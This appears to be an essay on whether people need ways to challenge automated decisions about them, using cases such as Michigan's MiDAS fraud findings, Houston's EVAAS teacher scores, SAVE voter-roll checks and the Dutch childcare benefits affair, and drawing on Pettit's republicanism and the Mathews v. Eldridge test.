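In July 2015 Mikhail Arroyo had an accident that left him unable to speak, walk or look after himself. His mother Carmen wanted him to live with her when he left treatment, so the manager of her apartment complex had him screened with CrimSAFE, a product that searches criminal records and tells landlords whether an applicant meets their criteria. It reported a disqualifying record, with no date, offence or outcome. Mikhail had no criminal convictions, but the manager turned him down without knowing what the record was about. In *What We Informationally Owe Each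 Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham point out that Carmen didn't know enough even to contest the refusal.

The manager formally made this decision, but the software's output determined it because the manager had no other basis for deciding. The first premise is true of cases like this, and it doesn't require that the decision be solely automated.

Practical control does not require a way to challenge most of the decisions software makes about people. Rubel and colleagues exclude music recommendations and suggested driving routes, and consider insurance premiums and air fares borderline. Even a serious refusal may have less effect than it seems to, since someone refused a loan by one bank may still get one from another.

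### Control through conduct

People control many things without arguing with anyone. A driver avoids speeding fines by watching her speed, and an applicant who knows that each missed payment lowers her score by 40 points can protect it by paying on time. This kind of control is often worth more than a chance to persuade an official, and its existence is a good objection to the second premise.

But changing her behavior helps a person only if the software has the facts about her conduct right. The Red Cross refused to hire Catherine Taylor of Arkansas after a background report from the company ChoicePoint listed a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. The charge belonged to a Catherine Taylor in Illinois. ChoicePoint could have told the two women apart by the Arkansas Taylor's address and Social Security number, which it had, but its "instant" report did not use them. She had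 no criminal history, so behaving better could not have fixed her record. At that point, she could only try to persuade someone that the report was wrong.

The reasons did not have to be her own. An auditor could have found the mistake, just as a lender that checks tax records would find a wrong income figure. The second premise is therefore too strong as it stands. Control requires that the facts in a person's favour reliably affect the decision, whether or not she presents them herself.

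Still, somebody needs a motive to look for errors. ChoicePoint told Taylor that it could not alter the sources of its data, so the next instant report on her would contain the same charge. Another company, PublicData.com, had an explicit policy of not changing records when people reported inaccuracies. People who cannot make firms like these consider a challenge have little reason to expect that anyone else will correct the file.

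### Going elsewhere

The obvious reply is that a person whom one firm treats badly can go to another. Suppose each lender has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a particular applicant. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that three of them all wrongly refuse her is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. She hardly needs an appeal. But if all three buy the same score from the same agency and follow it, they make the same mistake together, and the chance is still one in ten. It would be one in ten with thirty lenders.

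After the ChoicePoint report, Taylor found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. One of them, Tenant Tracker, screened her application for federal housing assistance, and its report included the charges from Illinois and a separate set against Chantel Taylor of Florida. Rubel and colleagues note that screening companies draw on one another's databases, so a mistake that one company removes can reappear in another's report. Taylor could meet the same false record when applying to a different employer or for a flat.

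A person who can't leave may still have another way to make her reasons count, contrary to part of the third premise. Rubel and colleagues suggest that Taylor could send employers a careful report of her own before they run the automated check. That might work if she knew which employers used such checks and if someone there read her report. But many people never learn that they were turned down for a job or a home because of a screening report, so they have no occasion to send their own.

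The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a person lacks practical control if a decision seriously affects her life, she can't escape it by going elsewhere, she can't challenge it, and nobody else reliably catches the mistakes.

### Michigan's fraud findings

All four conditions nearly held in Michigan, where an unemployed person can claim benefits from only one state agency. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. The system flagged 53,633 cases, according to the radio station Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

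Many of the findings arose because the agency averaged employers' quarterly wage figures over every week of the quarter. Suppose a man earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. His average over the thirteen weeks is $600 a week, so he appears to have hidden $600 of wages in every week that he claimed.

The agency sent many people its questions through online accounts, which they had little reason to check once their benefits had ended. If they didn't answer in time, the agency could find by default that they had committed fraud and charge a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits. Michigan Public reported that penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. That year the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the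 state budget.

The state reviewed some of the cases and found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had had some involvement. It reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. Staff may have prevented some mistakes, or they may have worked on stronger cases, but either way their involvement did not make the findings trustworthy.

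Some of the people whose fraud findings were reversed may have been overpaid. Wage averaging accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals, and the agency dropped those cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to provide. The figures therefore measure how many findings the agency could not support, which is the relevant measure when it accuses someone of fraud.

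The reasons for the reversals bear on the second premise. In 15 per cent of them, about 1,030 cases, the agency had reached the claimant and obtained information it had lacked before. These people had reasons that could change the result, but nobody had heard them. Only 0.5 per cent of the reversals, about 34, came from the state's hearing system sending a case back, although people who had already won outright at a hearing may not have been in the review at all. Almost 5,000 findings based on averaging were reversed together because the US Department of Labor, which had authority over the agency, disallowed the method. Without that challenge to the rule, claimants would have had to fight the findings one at a time.

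The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people it had falsely accused.

### How many errors appeals correct

Appeals can do less to reduce errors when most of the decisions are right. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If 20 per cent of the people wrongly refused appeal and 80 per cent of those win, appeals correct 16 errors and leave 84. If 5 per cent of the 900 people rightly refused also appeal, that adds 45 appeals, and if 10 per cent of those succeed, the reviewers create 4 or 5 new errors. After 65 appeals, the number of wrong outcomes has fallen from 100 to 88 or 89.

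The result depends much more on some of these assumptions than on others.

| Change to the assumptions | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4.5 | 88.5 |
| Reviewers grant every justified appeal | 20 | 4.5 | 84.5 |
| Reviewers reject every unjustified appeal | 16 | 0 | 84 |
| 40% of the wrongly refused appeal | 32 | 4.5 | 72.5 |
| All of the wrongly refused appeal | 80 | 4.5 | 24.5 |

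The share of wrongly refused people who appeal matters most. Even perfect reviewers would leave 80 wrong refusals in place, because 80 people never appealed. If twice as many people appealed, the original, fallible reviewers would leave 72 or 73. A lender that wants fewer errors should probably spend money on telling people what its file on them contains and how to object before spending more on training reviewers.

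Reviewing all 1,000 refusals would leave the lender worse off than no review, because at the same success rates the reviewers would correct 80 errors and make 90 new ones. Appeals do better because people know things about their own cases. In the example, 20 of the 65 people who appeal have been wronged, or 31 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of everyone refused. This comparison slightly understates how well full review would do, since the people who don't appeal probably include many hopeless cases that a reviewer would reject at once. In Michigan, where such a large share of the findings was unsupported, reviewing everything was plainly right.

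### Accuracy instead of appeals

A critic of appeals can turn this arithmetic around. If the lender improved its data and its model until only 10 refusals in 1,000 were wrong, it would help far more people than by keeping the old system and hearing appeals. And with so few errors left, appeals might do more harm than good. Let $q$ be the share of refusals that are wrong. Appeals correct more errors than they create only if

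$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times q > 0.05 \times 0.1 \times (1 - q)$$

The two sides are equal when $q$ is about 3 per cent. Below that level, on these assumptions, hearing appeals would make the lender's decisions less accurate.

This objection is serious and may be decisive for small consumer loans, but it assumes that a wrong refusal and a wrong approval are equally bad. If a wrong refusal is ten times as bad, as it might be with disability care, the break-even point falls to about 0.3 per cent, and few systems that make decisions about people's lives are that accurate.

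*Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas, 2025) accepts that people can reasonably take prescribed drugs without testing them, because the drugs meet set standards and the prescriber is qualified and accountable. It argues that people need to check automated decisions for themselves because these systems lack comparable oversight. This argument will lose force as regulators catch up, but the comparison with drugs also supports contestability in another way. Approval shows that a drug works well enough for most patients, so a patient who reacts badly still needs to be able to tell a doctor who can stop the treatment.

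### Who pays for an appeal

Appeals also take time and money, and much of the cost falls on people who never appeal. If each of the lender's 65 appeals costs 200, the total is 13,000. The appeals reduce the number of wrong outcomes by 11.5, so the lender pays about 1,130 for each one it avoids, and it will try to recover the money from its borrowers.

American courts weigh such costs with a test from a dispute over disability benefits. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled, told him why, and let him reply in writing. He replied, and the agency stopped the payments. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before he lost the income. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Supreme Court that it did not. Courts should consider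 three factors in such cases:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of wrongly taking it away under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguards would require.

Powell gave no formula, but the core of the test is easy to write as one. Let $r_0$ be the risk of a wrong outcome under the existing procedure, $r_1$ the risk with the extra safeguard, $L$ the harm that a wrong outcome does, and $C$ the cost of the safeguard per decision. The safeguard is worth having if

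$$(r_0 - r_1) \times L > C$$

For the invented lender, appeals reduce the risk of a wrong outcome from 0.1 to 0.0885 and cost 13 per refusal, so they are worth having if a wrong outcome causes harm of more than about 1,130.

Powell judged that each factor favoured the government. He thought losing disability benefits usually did less harm than losing welfare, because disability benefits don't depend on financial need and other aid exists, though he accepted that a full appeal took more than a year. He thought the risk of error was modest because the decision relied mostly on doctors' reports. He also warned that money spent protecting people who probably don't qualify "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

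The risk of error is particularly hard to estimate. The parties in the case offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3 per cent overall to 58.6 per cent for appealed reconsideration decisions. The invented lender has the same problem. It can observe that about 32 per cent of appeals succeed and that about 2 per cent of its refusals are reversed on appeal, but it can't observe the figure it needs, which is that 10 per cent of its refusals are wrong.

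Justice Brennan dissented, calling it speculative to assume that the harm would be limited. He pointed out that after the benefits stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and had their furniture repossessed, so the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. His objection concerns the size of $L$, and a judge could accept it and still use the test.

A deeper problem is that the test values a hearing only for the errors it prevents. If the agency makes no mistakes this year, $r_0$ equals $r_1$ and the left side is zero. But people who had no hearing have still lost a capability, because their reasons would not have counted if the agency had been wrong. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticises the test for its emphasis on technique and thinks the Court should have asked which values due process serves.

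One could add a term $K$ for the value of having a say:

$$(r_0 - r_1) \times L + K > C$$

Nobody knows how to measure $K$, so judges have a fair reason to be wary of it. But leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a value judgement. Powell himself wrote that the essence of due process is notice of the case against a person and an opportunity to meet it. Yet under the test, how much of an opportunity people get depends on a count of errors and costs.

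### What people need in order to act

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), offer the kind of theory that Mashaw found missing. They start from autonomy, which they understand as the ability to decide what matters to oneself and to live accordingly. To respect people's autonomy, an organisation must treat them in ways they could reasonably endorse. Whether people could endorse an automated system depends on how reliable it is, whether it assesses them on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some groups more than others without good reason.

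A system could do well on all of these and still leave people uninformed. Rubel and colleagues therefore add a claim to information, which they base on two kinds of agency: practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, and cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to think of it.

Practical agency gives a person a claim to information about a system if the system has restricted what she can do and weighs heavily on an important part of her life, and if the information would help her correct or soften its effects. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and purports to judge her on things she is responsible for. She also has a claim to correct false information about herself under much the same conditions. Taylor meets all of these conditions. She needed to know that the companies confused people with similar names and copied records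 from one another, and she needed them to fix her file.

A claim to information based on cognitive agency requires only that the stakes are high. By the time Carmen Arroyo learned why the complex had refused her son, it was too late to do anything useful. Rubel and colleagues argue that she still had a claim to know that the refusal was based on an automated check and that the check left out his present condition. With that information, she could judge for herself what had happened to her family. She didn't need the technical details to do so, which is why this kind of information is usually easier to provide.

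Rubel and colleagues apply the same distinction to Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after seeing his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. His lawyers needed to know whether the data were accurate and whether anyone had shown that the program worked for cases like his. Loomis himself had a claim to know that a proprietary program had played a part, how accurate its predictions were, and which factors had led to his sentence. They think the court respected his cognitive agency because the judge gave independent reasons for the sentence.

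Rubel and colleagues argue that these claims to information are defeasible, meaning that strong enough opposing reasons can override them, and that they weaken as the stakes fall and the expense rises. The claims therefore don't entitle everyone to information about everything. Rubel and colleagues also argue that people can have these claims even if most would never use the information, just as doctors must tell patients what a treatment involves even though few refuse it.

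Their account explains why a person's reasons should count, which is only assumed in the second premise. It is less useful to someone who objects to the rule itself. The claim to make corrections covers false information, so it would help the hypothetical applicant whose file lists the wrong income, but not the one whose file accurately records a payment she missed during a hospital stay. She could argue that the rule fails the test of reasonable endorsement, but that test is a standard for judging whole systems, and Rubel and colleagues do not turn it into a procedure she could start.

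### The Houston teachers' scores

Teachers in Houston had a procedure they could start, but it was of little use to them. From the 2011–12 school year, the school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher contributes to her students' test results. The model compares the growth in her students' scores with the state average. The district then used the ratio

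$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{EVAAS score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

to put her in one of five categories, the lowest of which began below −2. An expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01, but the two values led to different ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in each of the first three years between 20 and 25 per cent of them left.

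Texas law let a teacher facing dismissal bring a representative, question witnesses and present evidence, but she could not check her score. SAS kept its equations and code secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. If someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. The district said that correcting one teacher's score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report.

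One teacher's successful challenge could lower a colleague's score, but the colleague would have no good reason to object, since her old score relied on the same faulty data. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), disagreed with the school district and concluded that if each score depends on all the others, a teacher can't verify her own without the data behind everyone's.

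The Houston court relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed the samples. The controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director, but an appeals court held that they should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. The Houston court, which also cited the *Mathews* factors, held that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that if a public agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

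The court refused the district's request to throw out the teachers' procedural rights claim before trial. Rubel and colleagues write that it found a violation, but it had not decided that question. The district won on everything else, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and the court held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The teachers' best legal argument was therefore that they couldn't check the scores, rather than that the scores were bad. This counts against the view that accuracy is all that matters in such cases.

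Rubel and colleagues argue that information about the model would have given dismissed teachers grounds for an appeal and something to tell their next employer. They add that even teachers with no hope of getting their jobs back were entitled to a frank account of the model's flaws and of the district's unwillingness to pay for corrections.

The case never went to trial. The district had stopped calculating the scores in 2016, and *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported a settlement in October 2017. The district agreed to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017). It also promised not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them, as the national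 teachers' union announced in *Federal Suit Settlement* (AFT). The teachers never got to see how SAS had calculated their scores, but because of this promise they no longer needed to.

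## Whether political control requires a way to challenge decisions

The political part of Nussbaum's tenth capability is the ability to take part effectively in the choices that govern one's life, which most people would first associate with voting. Philip Pettit's theory of freedom and government provides the most developed argument that a wrong wage figure at a benefits agency is also a political matter, not only one for the office that keeps the file.

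### Freedom as non-domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests and opinions. This is domination even if it never interferes. A slave with a kind master may go for years without receiving an order, but Pettit counts him as unfree the whole time, because what he can do each day depends on the master's mood. Interference without domination is also possible. A man who wants to drink less might give a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tell her to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for it tonight and she refuses, she interferes with his choice, but he loses no freedom because she is following his own instructions.

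On this view, a person who cannot challenge a decision is less free, even when it goes her way, for the same reason that the subjects of Pettit's generous oil-rich ruler lack capabilities. Suppose a benefits agency's software approves a woman's claim in full every year, but the agency can change the software whenever it likes and answers no complaints. She is unfree before the first payment arrives and remains unfree despite the approvals.

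Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, think this mistakes a small risk for a present loss. They hold that people's freedom depends on what others will probably leave them able to do, so someone whose master almost certainly won't interfere is almost entirely free. On their view, if the agency's software is right 999 times in 1,000 and the agency has no reason to change it, the woman loses very little freedom. That is a fair point about how much she should worry, but a low probability of interference doesn't give her any say in what the agency does, and political control means having a say. One can prefer the critics' account of freedom in general and still accept Pettit's description of the woman's position as a citizen.

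A state constantly interferes with its citizens by taxing and punishing them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that it can do this without dominating them if they share equally in control over those in power. He proposes a "tough luck" test for whether they have enough control. Suppose a council puts a rubbish dump near someone's house. She can put the decision down to bad luck if her objections counted for as much as anyone else's, but not if she has good reason to think the council chose her street because few people there vote.

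Elections supply only part of this control. Pettit sometimes compares citizens to both authors and editors, because they help to write public policy as voters and can strike out parts of it by challenging it. In *Two-Dimensional Democracy, National and International* (2005), he points out that few people would call a country democratic if its courts were not independent, even if its elections were clean. He returned to the point in a seminar handout, *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025), where he criticises political scientists for defining democracy as the choice of rulers by competitive elections. He notes that the Greek word meant a system in which citizens have a good deal of equal power.

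*Republicanism* sets three conditions for effective contestation. Public bodies must base their decisions on reasons that people can dispute, people must have channels for disputing those decisions, and a forum must hear the dispute impartially and be able to act on it. A process can meet these conditions even when an appeal fails, since Pettit doesn't promise anyone a veto.

### Public bodies and their software

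Applied to automated decisions by public bodies, the argument runs as follows.

1. A public body dominates people if it has power over their choices that citizens do not control.
2. Public bodies exercise power of this kind when they use software to decide who gets a benefit, owes a penalty or stays on the electoral roll.
3. Citizens control how a body uses this power only if the people affected can make it answer for its decisions.
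4. So a public body whose automated decisions nobody can challenge dominates the people it decides about.

An obvious objection is that software's decisions don't vary with mood, as an official's can. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2023) argues that automation can make administration more democratic. An agency that relies on thousands of officials can depart from its statute because some of them shirk, take bribes or follow their own views. Software is built to optimize the objective its designers set. They have to state that objective mathematically, which may lead legislatures to write clearer laws.

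Coglianese is right about the officials, since someone who once had to stay on good terms with a caseworker no longer has to. Pettit should count that as a gain in freedom. But the people who design the system now have discretion over the objective, the data and the threshold, and Coglianese's claim explicitly depends on their being accountable to the public. The third premise is about what that accountability requires.

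He also thinks an agency can justify using a complex model by explaining in general terms how it works and showing that it performs as intended. An inspector who fines a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how thermometers work. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports the other side, because the food company can check the temperature with its own thermometer, while the Houston teachers had no way to check their scores independently.

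Under the practical argument, an auditor who catches mistakes without anyone having to complain could be enough. Such an auditor is harder to accept under the political argument, because if citizens can't prompt the auditor or question its findings, they depend on the goodwill of a second authority. An auditor that has to investigate complaints, and whose findings people can take to court, avoids this problem, but it does so by giving people a way to challenge decisions.

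### Private companies

Pettit applies the idea of domination to private power as well as to the state, but the argument about automated decisions doesn't apply to every company. A lender's customers are not its citizens, and nobody owes them a loan. Where many lenders use different rules, no single lender has much power over anyone.

In *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (2022), James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad argue that the software behind ride-hailing and food delivery helps the owners and managers of these firms dominate the workers. Jonne Maas makes a broader case in *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022). People subject to an automated system depend on those who develop and use it, and Maas regards this as domination as long as nobody can hold the developers and users accountable. Her remedies include external audits and designs that make systems easier to contest. In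 both accounts, people use software to dominate other people, so the fact that a program has no will of its own doesn't count against either account.

Bernd Hoeksema thinks this approach leaves too much out. In *Digital Domination and the Promise of Radical Republicanism* (2023), he argues that republicans should give priority to the economic and technical structures behind digital platforms, and use the idea of one party dominating another to understand particular relationships. If he is right, an appeals desk can protect a courier from a careless manager but barely reduces her dependence on the platform. That seems correct, though a courier whose account the platform has just closed may reasonably care more about protection from the manager.

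The argument therefore applies to companies that people depend on and can't easily leave, such as a platform that provides most of a courier's income or an agency whose scores every lender buys. Even then the connection with political control is indirect, because the courier's complaint as a citizen is that the state allows a company to hold this power over her without answering for it. The state could respond by requiring appeals, requiring notice periods, or making it easier for couriers to bargain through a union.

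### Whether elections are enough

A defender of elections can reply that individual appeals add nothing to political control. Voters choose the legislature, the legislature makes the rules, and agencies apply them. People who dislike the results can vote for someone else, whereas a person who appeals is pursuing a private interest, often before an unelected judge.

Elections are a poor instrument for this purpose, however, because a vote covers every issue at once and the people whom a faulty system harms are usually few. Take a country with 13 million voters and a parliament of 150 seats filled in proportion to votes. If software wrongly accuses 25,000 voters of fraud and every one of them switches party because of it, they move

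$$\frac{25{,}000}{13{,}000{,}000} \times 150 \approx 0.29$$

of a seat. They may persuade others, but only if those people hear about the problem and believe them, and someone whom the state has labelled a fraudster starts at a disadvantage.

A better reply applies when the agency has misapplied the rule. A legislature that passes a law against benefit fraud has not decided that a particular claimant committed fraud. If the agency wrongly finds that she did, it departs from what the voters' representatives chose. Her appeal helps to enforce their choice, so appeals of this kind are part of how electoral control works.

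The objection is much stronger when a person challenges the rule itself. If parliament knowingly chose a harsh rule, a judge who softens it replaces the majority's judgement with their own. Pettit would answer that a majority can dominate too, and that being one voter among millions gives a person almost no protection against it. But courts and tribunals can also get things wrong, and people with money and education use them more easily, which is a problem for a theory that gives so much importance to those who bring challenges.

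The defence of elections also takes for granted that everyone entitled to vote can do so.

### Automated checks of voter rolls

American states regularly search their voter rolls for people who have moved, died, registered twice or are not citizens. Many of these searches match records by name and date of birth, which produces more false matches than most people would expect. Suppose 1,000 men called John Smith are on the roll in one state and 800 in another, and that their birthdays are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. The number of pairs who share a birthday by pure chance is about

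$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 800}{21{,}900} \approx 37$$

None of these 37 pairs is one man registered twice.

In *One Person, One Vote*, Morse, Goel and colleagues (2020) estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots, though an audit suggested that the true rate may be lower because of small errors in the electronic records of who voted. They then tested a proposal to cancel the older registration whenever two registrations shared a name and birthdate. In states for which they also had Social Security data, this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. According to the Stanford Policy Lab's project website, the Interstate Crosscheck Program, a popular effort to prevent double voting, can burden voters on this scale.

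The largest current system, the Department of Homeland Security's SAVE, looks for noncitizens. It was originally a tool for checking whether immigrants qualified for public benefits, but in 2025 the department linked it to Social Security records and let states submit their whole voter rolls. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the government has since checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens.

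That is fewer than one voter in 2,000, but many of those flagged are citizens. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) puts the share at 22 per cent, citing a study of the program's effectiveness by the Bipartisan Policy Center. The study had detailed data from four jurisdictions, according to Nissenbaum's *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (2026). If the same share held everywhere, about 6,300 of the people flagged would be citizens. The center concluded that SAVE is useful as a first screen but performs poorly as the only check of citizenship.

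The mistakes mainly affect naturalised citizens. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the record may never be updated to show their citizenship. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that the Department of Homeland Security began using the expanded system while still adding data to it. The system still could not reliably search some of the department's most accurate citizenship records, because that requires an immigration number it cannot always find.

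Anthony Nel came to Texas from South Africa at the age of eight and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents did. In autumn 2025 he was one of 2,724 people Texas flagged after running its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that his county sent him one letter, which gave him 30 days to prove his citizenship. He had a passport but did not want to send a copy, and he had not found time to visit the office before the deadline passed. The county then cancelled his registration. According to the government's fact sheet, SAVE may not be able to confirm the citizenship of people in Nel's position. The later steps of SAVE's review process are not available for searches by Social Security number, which is how states check their rolls.

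Nel can contest the decision, and he will win as soon as he shows his passport. KERA News (2025) reported that voters can get back on the roll immediately by presenting proof of citizenship to county officials or at a polling place. This procedure is generous compared with the one for the Michigan fraud findings, but officials treat people who do not respond as if they had admitted they were not citizens. In Nel's county, 14 of the 84 people flagged proved that they were citizens, according to NPR (ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported 12), and another 14 had said on their registration forms that they were not. The other 56 either did not respond or had their letters returned by the post office, and the county removed them. On NPR's figures, anywhere from 17 to 83 per cent of those flagged could therefore be citizens.

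The more thoroughly officials checked, the more mistakes they found. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune gathered data from 97 Texas counties and found that just over 5 per cent of the people flagged there had turned out to be citizens. The state had not compared its list with the records of its own Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote when they get a driving licence. It eventually did so, and *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026) reported in July that the state had told counties to reinstate the citizens it found. *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (Contreras, 2026) reported that by September the state had confirmed that 578 of the 2,724, or 21 per cent, were citizens. The state also referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting to the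 attorney general, so the checks had a purpose. But it already had the proof of citizenship in its own files, and a primary election had taken place in the meantime.

Each office could say that another was responsible. The federal official in charge of SAVE said that states decide what to do with its results. The Texas secretary of state's office said that it is not an investigative agency and sent the names to the counties. Most of the counties that the head of their association had contacted just mailed letters, which left the voter as the only person required to establish the truth.

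Missouri told local officials to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote while it checked their status, before asking the voters anything. Local clerks of both parties objected, some because they recognised neighbours or people they had helped to register at naturalisation ceremonies. After a revision in January 2026, the list for St. Louis County fell from 691 names to 133. Zuzana Kocsisova, a citizen since 2019, was on the first list but not the second, and learned about it from a reporter. Because the clerks knew the voters and were willing to argue with the state, they protected people like her better than any appeal could have, since people can't appeal a suspension they haven't heard of. In St. Louis, the election board followed its attorney's advice and suspended nobody.

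A voter who wrongly loses her registration can't vote against the officials who removed her. Elections therefore give citizens control only if there is another way to correct mistakes about who may take part, and it has to work before polling day. Alabama removed 3,251 people from its active roll before the 2024 election, more than 2,000 of them by mistake, and a federal judge ordered the state to restore all the names in time for the vote. When a judge tried to restore about 1,600 names that Virginia had removed, the Supreme Court let the state keep them off the roll, according to The Washington Times (2025).

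The same kind of timing dispute over SAVE reached the Supreme Court. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded system because it violated privacy and administrative law. The Supreme Court suspended her order in September. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election but permits individual inquiries, which the majority said the order hindered. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had ignored the risk that states would cancel newly naturalised citizens' registrations.

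### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a harder test for every side of this argument, because the people affected had votes, a free press, an ombudsman and a right of appeal. The benefit covers part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. The tax authority pays the benefit to parents in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards.

From 2013 the authority used a risk model to decide which applications to check. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, gave new ones a risk score, and sent those with the highest scores to an official. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), the official received no information about why the model had given a file a high score. The Dutch Data Protection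 Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The model only selected people for a check. What ruined families was the rule that officials applied afterwards. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and she can prove that she paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share. She can account for €11,500 of the costs. A proportional rule would entitle her to

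$$10{,}000 \times \frac{11{,}500}{12{,}000} \approx 9{,}583$$

so she would owe about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owed €10,000. Over several years such debts could reach tens of thousands of euros, and parents whom the authority considered seriously at fault could not get an ordinary payment plan.

The model did not select all of the victims, because a fraud team also investigated whole childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for abruptly stopping the benefits of 232 families who used an agency in Eindhoven, and recommended compensation. The Ombudsman could not order the authority to pay, and it did not do so at the time.

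Parents could object to the tax authority, then go to a district court, and then to the Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government. For years the Council of State agreed with the authority that parents who had not paid their full share were entitled to nothing, and that the authority had to reclaim the whole sum, however hard this was on the family. The statute did not explicitly state the first rule, but once the court had adopted it, proving that she had paid €1,500 could not help a mother who had not paid her full share. The authority also left objections unanswered for long periods, and in some cases it withheld relevant documents from parents and judges.

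On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position on both points, although the wording of the law had not changed. It held that parents could receive the benefit in proportion to the costs they had paid, and that the authority could take hardship into account when it reclaimed money. Two years later, the court's administrative division reviewed its own decisions and admitted that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

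The government at first estimated that the affair had harmed about 26,000 parents. Nearly 70,000 eventually applied for compensation, and the authorities have recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims, each of whom receives at least €30,000.

In *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax authority, as well as parliament for passing harsh legislation and the administrative courts for failing to protect individuals. A second, broader inquiry reached similar conclusions in *Blind to People and the Law* (2024) and warned that the same could happen again.

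The affair suggests that elections are not enough. Parliament had demanded a hard line on fraud, and voters gave it little reason to reconsider until the scandal broke. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but two months later the prime minister's party again won the most seats. Its voters may have had good reasons to do with other issues, and an election is a poor way to correct a benefits rule because voters have to weigh many issues at once.

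The case is equally a problem for the view that a right of appeal is enough. Parents could appeal to a body with the power to help them, but for years it declined to use that power. By Pettit's standards, they had a channel for their complaints but no forum that would give those complaints proper weight.

### SyRI and collective challenges

The failure of so many separate appeals suggests the opposite objection, that individual appeals aren't really political. An appeal settles one person's case and leaves the rule in place for everyone else. It may even help the rule survive by letting the people angriest about it escape it. On this view, only people acting together can exercise political control. *Freedom and political form*, a critique of Pettit's theory of democracy, argues that the theory leaves no role for "the people" as an actor that can transform society. Citizens in his theory edit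 what the government produces, and he has often preferred to send disputes to courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, away from the pressure of popular debate.

The Dutch case against SyRI supports this objection. The Dutch government had used SyRI, a system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, in several poorer neighbourhoods. It combined public bodies' data on residents' work, taxes, property, debts, benefits and much else, and used a risk model to report people as worth investigating. The law did not require anyone to tell these people that they had been reported. The government also kept the model and its risk indicators secret, because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

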